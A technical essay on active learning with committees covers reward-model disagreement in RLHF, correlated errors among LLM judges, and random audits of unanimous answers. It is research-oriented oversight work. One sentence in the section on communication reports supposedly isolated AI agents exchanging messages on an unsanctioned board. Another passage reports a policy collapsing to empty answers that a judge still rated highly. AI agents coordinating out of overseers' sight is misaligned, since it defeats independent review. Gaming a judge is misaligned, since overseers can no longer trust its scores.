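When several annotators label the same item, there may be no true label to judge their errors against, as Yan, Fung and colleagues point out in *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources*. Two reviewers who disagree on whether a teasing headline is clickbait may have noticed all the same things about it but define clickbait differently. This differs from a radiologist overlooking a fracture, which is a mistake that a second look or a later scan will show.

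Asking each expert about the same items twice, some weeks apart, helps distinguish slips from differences of judgement. Suppose two experts each repeat their own yes-or-no answers on 95% of items but agree with each other on only 80%. If random slips explained all the disagreement, they would agree with each other on about 95% too. The gap implies that their settled opinions differ on about one item in six. One of them may still be wrong on those items, since a misconception is as stable as a considered judgement. The team therefore also needs the experts' reasons and, where there is one, the eventual outcome.

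Another independent label helps to correct an expert's slip, but if the profession is divided 60 to 40 over an item, it only shows which side one more expert is on. Estimating the division to within ten percentage points would take about 100 experts. A majority vote of three would hide the division and record one side's view as fact. The team could instead train the model to predict the share of experts who would say yes. If it needs a single answer, it can decide where to draw the line between yes and no and write that into the labelling instructions, which settles every item of that kind at once.

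## Reward models that disagree about which answer people prefer

People who can't agree on how to score an answer can often still say which of two answers is better. Chatbot developers collect these comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer. A second model, called the *policy*, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

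*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 preference comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. A committee of reward models might reduce this work by selecting the comparisons on which its members disagree.

### Measuring disagreement on a pair

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

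P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both predict that 73% of people will prefer the first answer. If the second model scores every answer 5 points higher than the first model does, the two models make the same prediction for every pair, and no comparison between answers can distinguish them. A learner that measured disagreement by the spread of scores on a single answer would wrongly find that these models disagree strongly.

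The committee therefore has to compare its members' predictions for pairs of answers. The table shows three reward models' predictions for three pairs, along with each pair's average divergence, as defined earlier.

| Pair | Score differences | Probability that people prefer A | Average divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0.525, 0.475, 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Conflict | 2, −2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.5 | 0.32 |
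| Clear win | 8, 4, 6 | 0.9997, 0.98, 0.998 | 0.007 |

The first two pairs resemble the coin flip and the split item in the earlier table. A label would give the models about 0.32 bits of information on the conflict but almost none on the toss-up. The score differences are equally spread out in the second and third pairs, but in the third all the models give A a high probability of being preferred. Most of the experiments below use the variance of the predicted probabilities, which also ranks the conflict far above the other two.

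### Clips of robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this kind of selection to teach simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. Each of three reward models learned from its own resample of these comparisons. The system gathered ten times as many pairs as it would show people, then showed them those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

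Robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. Choosing comparisons better could therefore save little money in this case, but it could save more on a task where an expert needs five minutes per pair.

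Christiano and colleagues tested the selection rule by replacing it with random choice and changing nothing else. Selecting by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving say it helped on about three quarters of them. Christiano and colleagues call the variance a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the policy. The labels in this test came from a program that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, so the test doesn't show whether selecting by disagreement works better than random choice when people judge the clips.

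Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did more consistent damage. When Christiano and colleagues tried this, the policy later reached situations that no comparison had covered. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model needed comparisons of the current policy's behavior, regardless of how the system chose among them.

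If clips are drawn from the current policy, its behaviour may become too uniform to provide useful comparisons, because the policy is learning to maximise the predicted reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such methods, conjectures that this is why results varied so much between runs of the same program. One proposed remedy is to slow the policy's learning so that its behaviour stays varied for longer.

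In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) made the clips more varied before requesting any labels. An untrained robot moves its joints at random, so a person comparing two clips of it has little to judge. They first let the robot explore for 10,000 steps, rewarding it for reaching positions unlike those it had already visited. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, this exploration improved final performance. It also helped their version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two of three tasks.

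Lee and colleagues separately tested the choice of pairs, using three reward models and a scripted teacher that knew the true reward. Choosing pairs by disagreement or by uncertainty sampling beat random choice on the four-legged task, but neither helped on two simpler tasks.

### Committees that start from one language model

Gleave and Irving tested disagreement-based active learning with reward models that predicted which of two summaries people preferred. Each committee member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new final layer with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the labels.

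The learner could reveal 4,096 human labels from an existing set of 92,858 comparisons. For each label, it drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the pair its selection rule ranked highest. Over five runs, choosing by the variance among committee members did not significantly beat random choice, and neither did uncertainty sampling or a rule that picked a member at random and followed its scores.

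The fault could have been in the disagreement scores, in the rule that used them or in the data, if all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the scores, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth, which let them measure a committee's error on each pair exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

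The committee's average prediction was nevertheless well calibrated. When it gave an outcome a probability of 70%, people chose that outcome about 70% of the time. So the committee measured the total uncertainty about a pair well, but the epistemic part poorly.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, which also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models, or building uncertainty into pretraining itself. They tested neither, so their diagnosis remains a conjecture, though the weak correlation fits it.

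Active learning may also have had little room to improve accuracy on this task. Even when trained on all the comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with human labels only about 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The learner could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the near-duplicates that a learner collects when it selects only by epistemic uncertainty. Its method also favours a varied set of prompts, and needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. This is some of the best evidence for active selection with human labels, but the gain can't be credited to disagreement alone.

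### Random heads on a shared network

An *epistemic neural network* takes an index as an extra input and gives a different plausible prediction for each index value, so one network can supply a committee. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a simple version from ten small networks, or heads, that take the same internal representation from Google's Gemini Nano language model as input. Each head starts from its own random weights, and training penalises it for moving far from them. This keeps the heads' scores different where the labels don't determine the score.

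For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 answers, and a selection rule chose two of them for comparison. A simulator then labeled which of the two was better. The simulator was a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro, and it agreed with human labels on about 75% of test comparisons. Its labels were very noisy because it sampled each one from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Two labels for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average.

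Dwaracherla and colleagues compared two rules for using the committee to choose a pair of answers. *Infomax* chooses the two answers for which the predicted preference varies most between heads. *Double Thompson sampling* picks a head at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then keeps picking heads until one scores a different answer highest, so both answers have some chance of being the best.

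Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. It can use comparisons to refine the scores of answers that all the heads already score low, a weakness it shares with BALD. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random sampling reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule that used a single reward model, so the committee helped in some way beyond favoring high-scoring answers.

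These heads all use one frozen representation, so they share even more than Gleave and Irving's committee members did, and they can't make up for information the representation lacks. This may have been less of a problem with the simulated judge, because it came from the same family of models as the learner. Human judges may care about qualities that the representation doesn't capture.

### Choosing the answers and choosing the pairs

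The same group at Google DeepMind later applied the approach to training a policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters and a committee of 100 heads. The judge was again a simulator, this time based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. According to the paper's review, earlier work on active exploration had reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

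Two changes lie behind this result, and the experiment partly separates them:

- In the conventional version, the original model wrote all the answers before any training on preferences began.
- In the online version, the policy and the reward model learned after every 64 comparisons. The updated policy wrote 16 answers to each new prompt, and a random two went to the judge.
- In the full version, the two answers on which the heads disagreed most went to the judge instead.

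Each step raised the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the policy's answer to the original model's. The tenfold figure covers both steps, but only the second, from random pairs to disputed ones, measures the value of disagreement. The first step combines several changes, because the online version also trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers and needed a small adjustment to the learning rule to keep performance from collapsing.

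One prompt from their tests, which asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative, shows what the last step does. The reward models disagreed least about the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those reveals almost nothing about what people want. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral."

Choosing the most disputed pair is essentially the infomax rule that did worse in the 2024 experiment. It may have succeeded here because the answers came from a policy that kept improving. As poor answers became rarer, more of the disputes were about which of two good answers was better. If so, the two gains depend on each other.

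Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with a million comparisons being as effective as a billion. They get this figure by extrapolating from fitted curves, and the curve for conventional RLHF has to hold for 5,000 times as many comparisons as they used.

### Theory for both choices

Mathematical work makes the same distinction. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes ordinary online RLHF as passive exploration, because the answers vary only through the policy's own randomness. Several methods instead add a bonus that makes the reward model overestimate answers whose reward is uncertain, so the policy generates more of them and people can judge them.

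*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some of these optimistic methods explore inefficiently, and proposes one that aims to reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. It also proves that the new method's *regret*, the total reward lost by not always giving the best answer, grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, so the average loss per comparison shrinks. The regret proof covers only a simplified problem with a fixed set of possible answers and no prompts.

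*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for choosing which pairs to label and bounds how far the final policy's reward falls short of the best possible. The bound shrinks as 1/√T after T comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. It also includes a factor for how flat the Bradley-Terry curve is. The curve is flat where one answer is much better than the other, because people nearly always choose the better one and their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

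In analyses of this kind, this factor is typically the reciprocal of the curve's lowest slope, or about 22,000 if scores can differ by as much as 10. Das and colleagues reduce the dependence on this factor to its square root, or about 150 in this example. Ji, He and Gu have also studied comparisons as a *dueling bandit*, where the learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes in its overview another method, which models labellers' expertise to choose labellers as well as comparisons.

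### Active selection without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability during training as its reward:

r(answer) = β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model),

where the constant β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. If training has doubled an answer's probability, its reward is β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

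*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposes two scores that can be computed from the policy alone. One is the entropy of the policy's answers to a prompt, estimated from a few samples. The other is the policy's certainty about which of two answers people will prefer, computed from its own rewards. Both are easy to add to existing software, but they come from one model, so they don't measure disagreement among the members of a committee.

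*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-step version that first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest difference in reward. The second step therefore selects pairs about which the policy is confident, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Labelling these pairs can reveal confident mistakes but adds little when the policy is right. The first step tends to favour prompts that need long answers, because the entropy adds up over the words of an answer.

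The experiments used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, 10,000 examples per task and only simulated judges. For the largest model, the judges were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, each of which supplied the labels and then evaluated the result. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy to its starting point, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Random choice | Active choice |
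|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Active choice had a higher average than random choice in 10 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model that Oh and colleagues report. It also took 181 seconds per round instead of 9. They argue that a pretrained model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it well.

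The experiment didn't include committees, so its result counts against these scores more than against committees. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs by disagreement among 100 heads, so the gains they found are compatible with this result. Both experiments drew answers from the current policy, so the contrast shows that online generation doesn't guarantee a gain from choosing the pairs.

### Better scores and better answers

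A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that it scores the 1% that are nonsense above everything else. It would do very well on random comparisons. But if a system writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of keeping nonsense, because that is the chance that at least one of the 100 is nonsense. Reinforcement learning also steers the policy toward such answers, so a few errors among the highest-scoring answers can matter more than average accuracy.

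The studies differ in how much of this they measured. Gleave and Irving measured only the reward model's accuracy and trained no policy. Dwaracherla and colleagues also trained no policy, but they used the reward model to select the best of 100 answers, which tests it on the answers it overrates. In their experiment, a single reward model and the epistemic network predicted individual comparisons about equally well after 40,000 labels. The network was much better at predicting several labels jointly, which requires representing its remaining uncertainty. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this ability, which made the better selection possible.

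Das and colleagues report gains over random choice in both the reward model and the resulting policy when using GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. They again found a better policy with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a dataset of conversations. Christiano and colleagues could check their policies against the true reward of each game or robot task, but no such reward exists for open-ended answers.

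Most of the language experiments use a simulated judge to measure whether the policy has improved, but Oh and colleagues show that this can be misleading. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter model trained for harmlessness gave shorter and shorter answers until all 16 sampled answers were empty. The judge, a reward model built for safety, still scored this model above its starting point more than 70% of the time. Active choice prevented some such collapses, but in other settings the policy collapsed under active choice but not under random choice.

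Asghari and colleagues used a much stronger judge, and one of their examples shows a real improvement, with a correct solution to an arithmetic problem replacing a wrong one. But the same simulator supplied the labels and measured the tenfold gain, so the figure describes how quickly the policy learned to produce answers that simulator rates highly. Human judgements could settle whether people would also prefer those answers. About 400 comparisons on random prompts, between a policy trained on disputed pairs and one trained on the same number of random pairs, would measure people's preference to within five percentage points.

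## Errors that a committee of capable models shares

The committees described so far learn from the labels they request. A team can also give each question to a few trained language models, accept the answers they all agree on, and pay an expert to answer the rest. The expert's answers correct individual items but leave the models unchanged. This method costs least with good models, because they rarely disagree and the expert sees few questions, but it works only if their unanimous answers are right.

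### The premise that fails

In the noise-free theory, three premises guarantee that a unanimous answer is correct:

1. One of the candidate classifiers labels every item correctly.
2. That classifier is still in the version space.
3. Every classifier in the version space gives this item the same label.

The first premise fails for finished language models because they all make mistakes, so the correct classifier isn't on the committee. The second premise adds nothing because nobody removes a model, and a team can check the third by running the models.

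A weaker premise, that at least one model is right on each item, would be enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that this held for 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could agree on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. A committee of two or three is much less protected against shared errors, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

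In query by committee, disagreement between two members measured their error only because of the assumption about the prior. No comparable assumption holds for finished language models. Two models that learned the same mistake from the same web pages can be wrong far more often than they disagree.

### Two models and 10,000 items

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no items with error rates a and b, and both are wrong on a share j of the items. The first model alone is wrong on a − j and the second alone on b − j. The models differ on exactly these items, so

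disputed share = (a − j) + (b − j) = a + b − 2j.

If an expert settles every dispute correctly, the remaining errors are the items that both models got wrong, which are a share j of all items. The table shows the result for 10,000 items when each model has an error rate of 10%.

| Joint error rate | Disputes to review | Errors left | Error rate among agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1,800 | 100 | 1.2% |
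| 5% | 1,000 | 500 | 5.6% |
| 6% | 800 | 600 | 6.5% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

As the models become more alike, the review takes less work but becomes more misleading. The 5% row matches the assumption behind query by committee, because the disputed share in that row equals each model's error rate.

Reviewing disputed items does not show how many errors remain. In this example, the first model is wrong in half of the disputes, so the expert corrects one of its errors for every two items reviewed, whether 100 errors remain or 600. The number of disputes does not show how many remain either. Two models that err independently on 4.2% of items would also produce about 800 disputes but leave only about 17 errors. To tell these cases apart, the team needs expert labels for some undisputed items, such as those from a random audit.

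When items have more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If both are wrong on 6% of 10,000 items but give the same wrong answer on only 60% of those, rather than all of them, disagreements rise from 800 to 1,040 and the errors left fall from 600 to 360.

### What a third model adds

A third model helps when it is right on an item that the first two got wrong, because the disagreement sends the item to the expert. How often this happens depends on the *error correlation*, which is 0 when two models err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. For two models with the same error rate e, it is (j − e²)/(e − e²), where j is the share of items that both get wrong. This gives 0.56 in the example that leaves 600 errors.

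Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives a formula for the share of items on which a whole panel gives the same wrong answer. It assumes that items vary in difficulty and that models err independently on items of equal difficulty. For yes-or-no items and M equally accurate models with error correlation ρ, the formula becomes

e × (ek + 1)/(k + 1) × … × (ek + M − 1)/(k + M − 1), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

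The table again uses 10,000 items and error rates of 10%. The expert reviews every item on which the panel is not unanimous.

| Models | Disputes, correlation 0.56 | Errors left | Disputes, independent errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 600 | 1,800 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 450 | 2,700 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,650 | 310 | 4,100 | under 1 |
| 10 | 2,190 | 190 | 6,510 | under 1 |

A weaker model with different faults can expose more errors than another model of the same kind. Suppose the third model errs on 30% of items, independently of the other two. It is right on 420 of the 600 shared errors, leaving 180. But it also contradicts the first two on many items they got right, which raises the number of disputes to 3,800. The 3,000 extra reviews uncover 420 errors, about one for every seven reviews. A third model like the first two uncovers only about 150, but with just 400 extra reviews.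 The weaker model is worth adding mainly when catching an error is worth many extra reviews.

The third model's disagreement has to trigger a review, because under a majority vote the first two models would outvote it on all 600 shared errors. Voting didn't help with Colombian law either, where the majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%.

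### How much errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 four-option questions for the HELM leaderboard, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

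Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, but different companies' models could also have almost identical wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

Random guessing is a low baseline for judging shared errors, because almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and allowed for this by checking how strongly the other models favoured the same wrong answers. They also measured how similar two models were by how much better their free-text answers compressed together than separately. On a scale of shared errors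 where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the least similar 0.09. A team could use the compression measure to choose more varied models without labels, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

Asking one model repeatedly is the easiest way to form a committee, but usually a poor one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. By a standard formula, n votes with error correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and adding more runs cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.5.

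A model that repeats an answer can also seem confident when it is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers matched, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

The worked example is realistic for more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better in 400 comparisons. Each comparison is a two-way choice, so the arithmetic above applies. The models were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time. Over 10,000 comparisons, two such judges would disagree about 600 times and both be wrong about 500 times.

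Choosing judges from different companies didn't reduce the overlap. Across the six frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. But the small judges were right just 66% of the time, so adding one to a frontier pair would lead to many extra reviews for each error found, much like the weak third model in the example.

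### Whether overlap rises with capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested for such a trend in 130 models. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for chance agreement with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa.

In the example with 800 disputes, the models agree on 92% of items, whereas independent errors would produce 82% agreement, so the similarity is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

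Goel and colleagues divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its own group. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Likewise, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that, on Helm, two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, compared with 74% for two models one standard deviation above average.

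The strongest judges' errors are more correlated, but two of these judges share fewer errors in total. The small open-weight judges had an error correlation of 0.20 and erred about 34% of the time, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16% of comparisons, against 5% for two of the strongest judges. A second judge of similar strength shares just under half of a small judge's errors and almost two thirds of a strongest judge's, so disagreement exposes a smaller fraction of the errors that better models make.

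Part of the overlap could come from difficulty, since the hardest items may defeat every model for different reasons. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Hossain and colleagues found that controlling for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among frontier judges when difficulty was measured by open-weight judges, but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.28 when it was measured by the other frontier judges. Difficulty matters for explaining the trend but not for the review, because the review can't detect an error that both models make, whether or not the item is hard.

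Faulty answer keys are a more serious objection. If a reference answer is wrong and two good models both give the right answer, both are marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. Suppose 5% of the reference answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong. Two models that err independently on 3.5% of items would appear to err on about 8%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.55. For two models that err independently on 34% of items, the correlation would be about 0.02. Faulty keys could therefore make overlap seem to rise with capability even if all real errors were independent.

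Such keys are more common in some benchmarks than in others. In physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced 63% of the apparent errors its experts audited to faults in the benchmarks. Hossain and colleagues tested their result by reversing up to 10% of the reference labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the open-weight judges, for which the calculation above predicts little effect.

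Their data also allow a rough check on the frontier judges. At least five of the six frontier judges disagreed with the reference answer on 14 of the 400 comparisons. On those 14, an average of 4.4 of ten open-weight judges also disagreed with it, compared with 3.7 normally. If the reference answers were wrong and the open-weight judges performed as usual, about 6.3 would disagree. Since 4.4 lies between 3.7 and 6.3, faulty references seem to explain some of the shared errors but not all, though 14 comparisons are too few to settle it.

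*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. Part of this correlation comes from chance in the events themselves, because two ideal forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have the same error whether or not it happens.

The clearest evidence that disagreement among capable models can still reveal their errors comes from mathematics. Liu gave 500 problems to a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. All four agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. A wrong calculation can produce many different numbers, so models that fail on the same problem usually give different answers.

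The panel did worse on multiple-choice questions, where there are fewer possible wrong answers. Its members gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of a set of mostly ten-option questions, and on 3.0% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the science errors came from a shared habit, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit. Those percentages may not be typical, because the panel's consensus was right on only 37% of the science questions. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, was right on about half of them in Ding's data, so a fault in Liu's set-up may have lowered the scores.

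*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that six frontier models solved largely different visual tasks. This is weaker evidence against shared errors, because the best model solved only 9 of the 85 tasks and the scores imply that at least 37 were solved by none of the six. A committee could still flag those tasks if the models' wrong answers differed.

The cause of the overlap is uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests shared training data, similar architectures and training on human preferences as causes. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models on preference data, the models' error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of the much longer training of frontier models.

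### Agreement through communication or training

All these calculations assume the models answer separately. A model that sees another's answer may adopt it. Suppose the second model copies the first on half of the disputes in the example with 800. Disputes fall to 400, and because the first model is wrong on half of the 400 copied answers, the errors left rise from 600 to 800. Running the models separately may not prevent this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes supposedly isolated AI agents that exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

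Training can make models agree even if they never exchange messages. If reviewers check only disputed answers, they won't catch a mistake that all the models make. Training that rewards answers for passing review then favours the answer other models are likely to give, even when a less common answer is right.

Liu trained small models on solutions whose answers matched those of other models, and this gave most of the improvement that training on correct labels did. But the method also rewards any mistake that the other models share. A drop in disagreements after such training doesn't by itself show whether the models have become more accurate or only more alike.

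## Sending disputed answers to experts and auditing the rest

Experts can spend their time correcting individual answers, labelling training examples, or estimating how often the models are wrong. Using disagreement between models to choose what experts review works well for corrections and less reliably for training, but it gives misleading estimates of the error rate.

In the earlier example, two models each err on 10% of 10,000 yes-or-no items, and both are wrong on the same 600. They disagree on 800 items and agree on 9,200. The team keeps the first model's answer unless an expert corrects it. That model is wrong on about 50 of every 100 disputed items, compared with 10 of every 100 random items and 6 or 7 of every 100 unanimous ones. An expert who wants to correct as many answers as possible should therefore start with the disputed items.

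A training label also has to improve predictions on other items. A dispute over a one-off case may be worth settling to get that case right, but the label does little to improve the models' other predictions. Only labels on unanimous items can correct the mistakes that all the models share.

Disputed items alone give a wrong estimate of the error rate, however many of them the expert reviews. The first model is wrong on half of the disputed items but only 10% of all items. Dividing the 400 errors the expert found by all 10,000 items gives 4%, which is too low because it counts every unreviewed answer as correct.

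### A review queue with random audits

A team can combine corrections with a sound estimate as follows:

1. Each model answers every item without access to the other models' answers.
2. The team groups answers that mean the same thing and scores the disagreement on each item, for example by vote entropy.
3. It reserves a fixed share of the review budget, say a fifth, for a random audit of the unanimous items.
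4. It spends the rest on disputed items, starting with the highest scores.
5. Experts receive both kinds of item in one shuffled queue, without the models' answers, so they can't treat the audits as a formality.
6. The team corrects the reviewed answers and uses the audits to estimate how many errors remain.

With a budget of 1,000 reviews, the team in the example can settle all 800 disputes and audit 200 unanimous items. The team finds about 13 errors in the audit, a rate of 6.5% with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. This suggests roughly 600 errors among all the unanimous items, and probably between 300 and 900. The audit corrects few answers, but without it the team could not tell whether 20 errors remained or 900.

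If the budget doesn't cover expert review of every disputed answer, the team also needs to audit a random sample of those it skips, because audits of unanimous answers don't measure the error rate on disputed ones.

An error found in an audit can also help the team find others. If several of the 13 errors concern the same drug, the team can review every answer about that drug. The estimate should still come from the original random sample, because the extra answers came from a search for errors.

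### How many audits are enough

Suppose a shared error affects a fraction p of the unanimous answers. If the team audits n of these answers at random, it misses the error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the team needs about 3/p audits for a 95% chance of finding the error at least once. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

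| Share of unanimous answers affected | Audits for a 95% chance of meeting one | Chance that 200 audits meet one |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 46 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 300 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2% |

By the same rule, if the team audits 200 answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/200, or 1.5%. There could still be as many as 138 errors among the 9,200 unanimous answers.

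These numbers assume that the expert recognises the error when it comes up, and they apply only to finding one example of it. Measuring how often the error occurs takes far more audits, about 2,300 to measure a rate of 6.5% to within one percentage point.

Small random audits can therefore rule out a common fault but not a rare one. If one unanimous answer in 1,000 recommends a fatal dose, 200 audits will probably miss all of them, and 3,000 audits at five minutes each would take 250 hours. (In a pool of only 9,200 items, about 2,600 audits would do, because the expert never draws the same item twice. That is still more than a quarter of the pool.)

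The team can find a grave error with fewer audits if it knows where one could occur. Suppose fatal doses are possible only in questions about children, which make up 2% of the unanimous items. The same errors then affect 5% of that group, and 60 audits there give a 95% chance of finding one. But the audited items no longer represent the whole pool, so the team can't simply average the results.

### Valid estimates from targeted reviews

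*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to choose items unevenly and still get an unbiased estimate. The method assigns each item a probability of review, draws items at random according to those probabilities, and weights each reviewed item by the inverse of its probability. Importance-weighted active learning uses the same weighting to train classifiers.

Let Yᵢ be 1 if the answer to item i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let f(Xᵢ) be a prediction of Yᵢ from what the team knows before any review, π(Xᵢ) the probability of review, and ξᵢ a marker that equals 1 if an expert reviews the item and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate over n items is

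(1/n) × Σ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ) ].

The first term adds up the predictions, and the second corrects that sum using the reviews. Dividing by π makes up for the items that nobody reviewed, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are badly wrong.

Suppose the team in the example predicts an error rate of 50% on disputed items and 2% on unanimous ones. It reviews each disputed item with probability 1/2 and each unanimous one with probability 1/23, or about 400 items of each kind.

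| | Disputed items | Unanimous items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 800 | 9,200 |
| Errors predicted | 400 | 184 |
| Items reviewed | 400 | 400 |
| Errors predicted among the reviewed items | 200 | 8 |
| Errors found among the reviewed items | 200 | 26 |
| Correction | 0 × 2 = 0 | 18 × 23 = 414 |
| Estimated errors | 400 | 598 |

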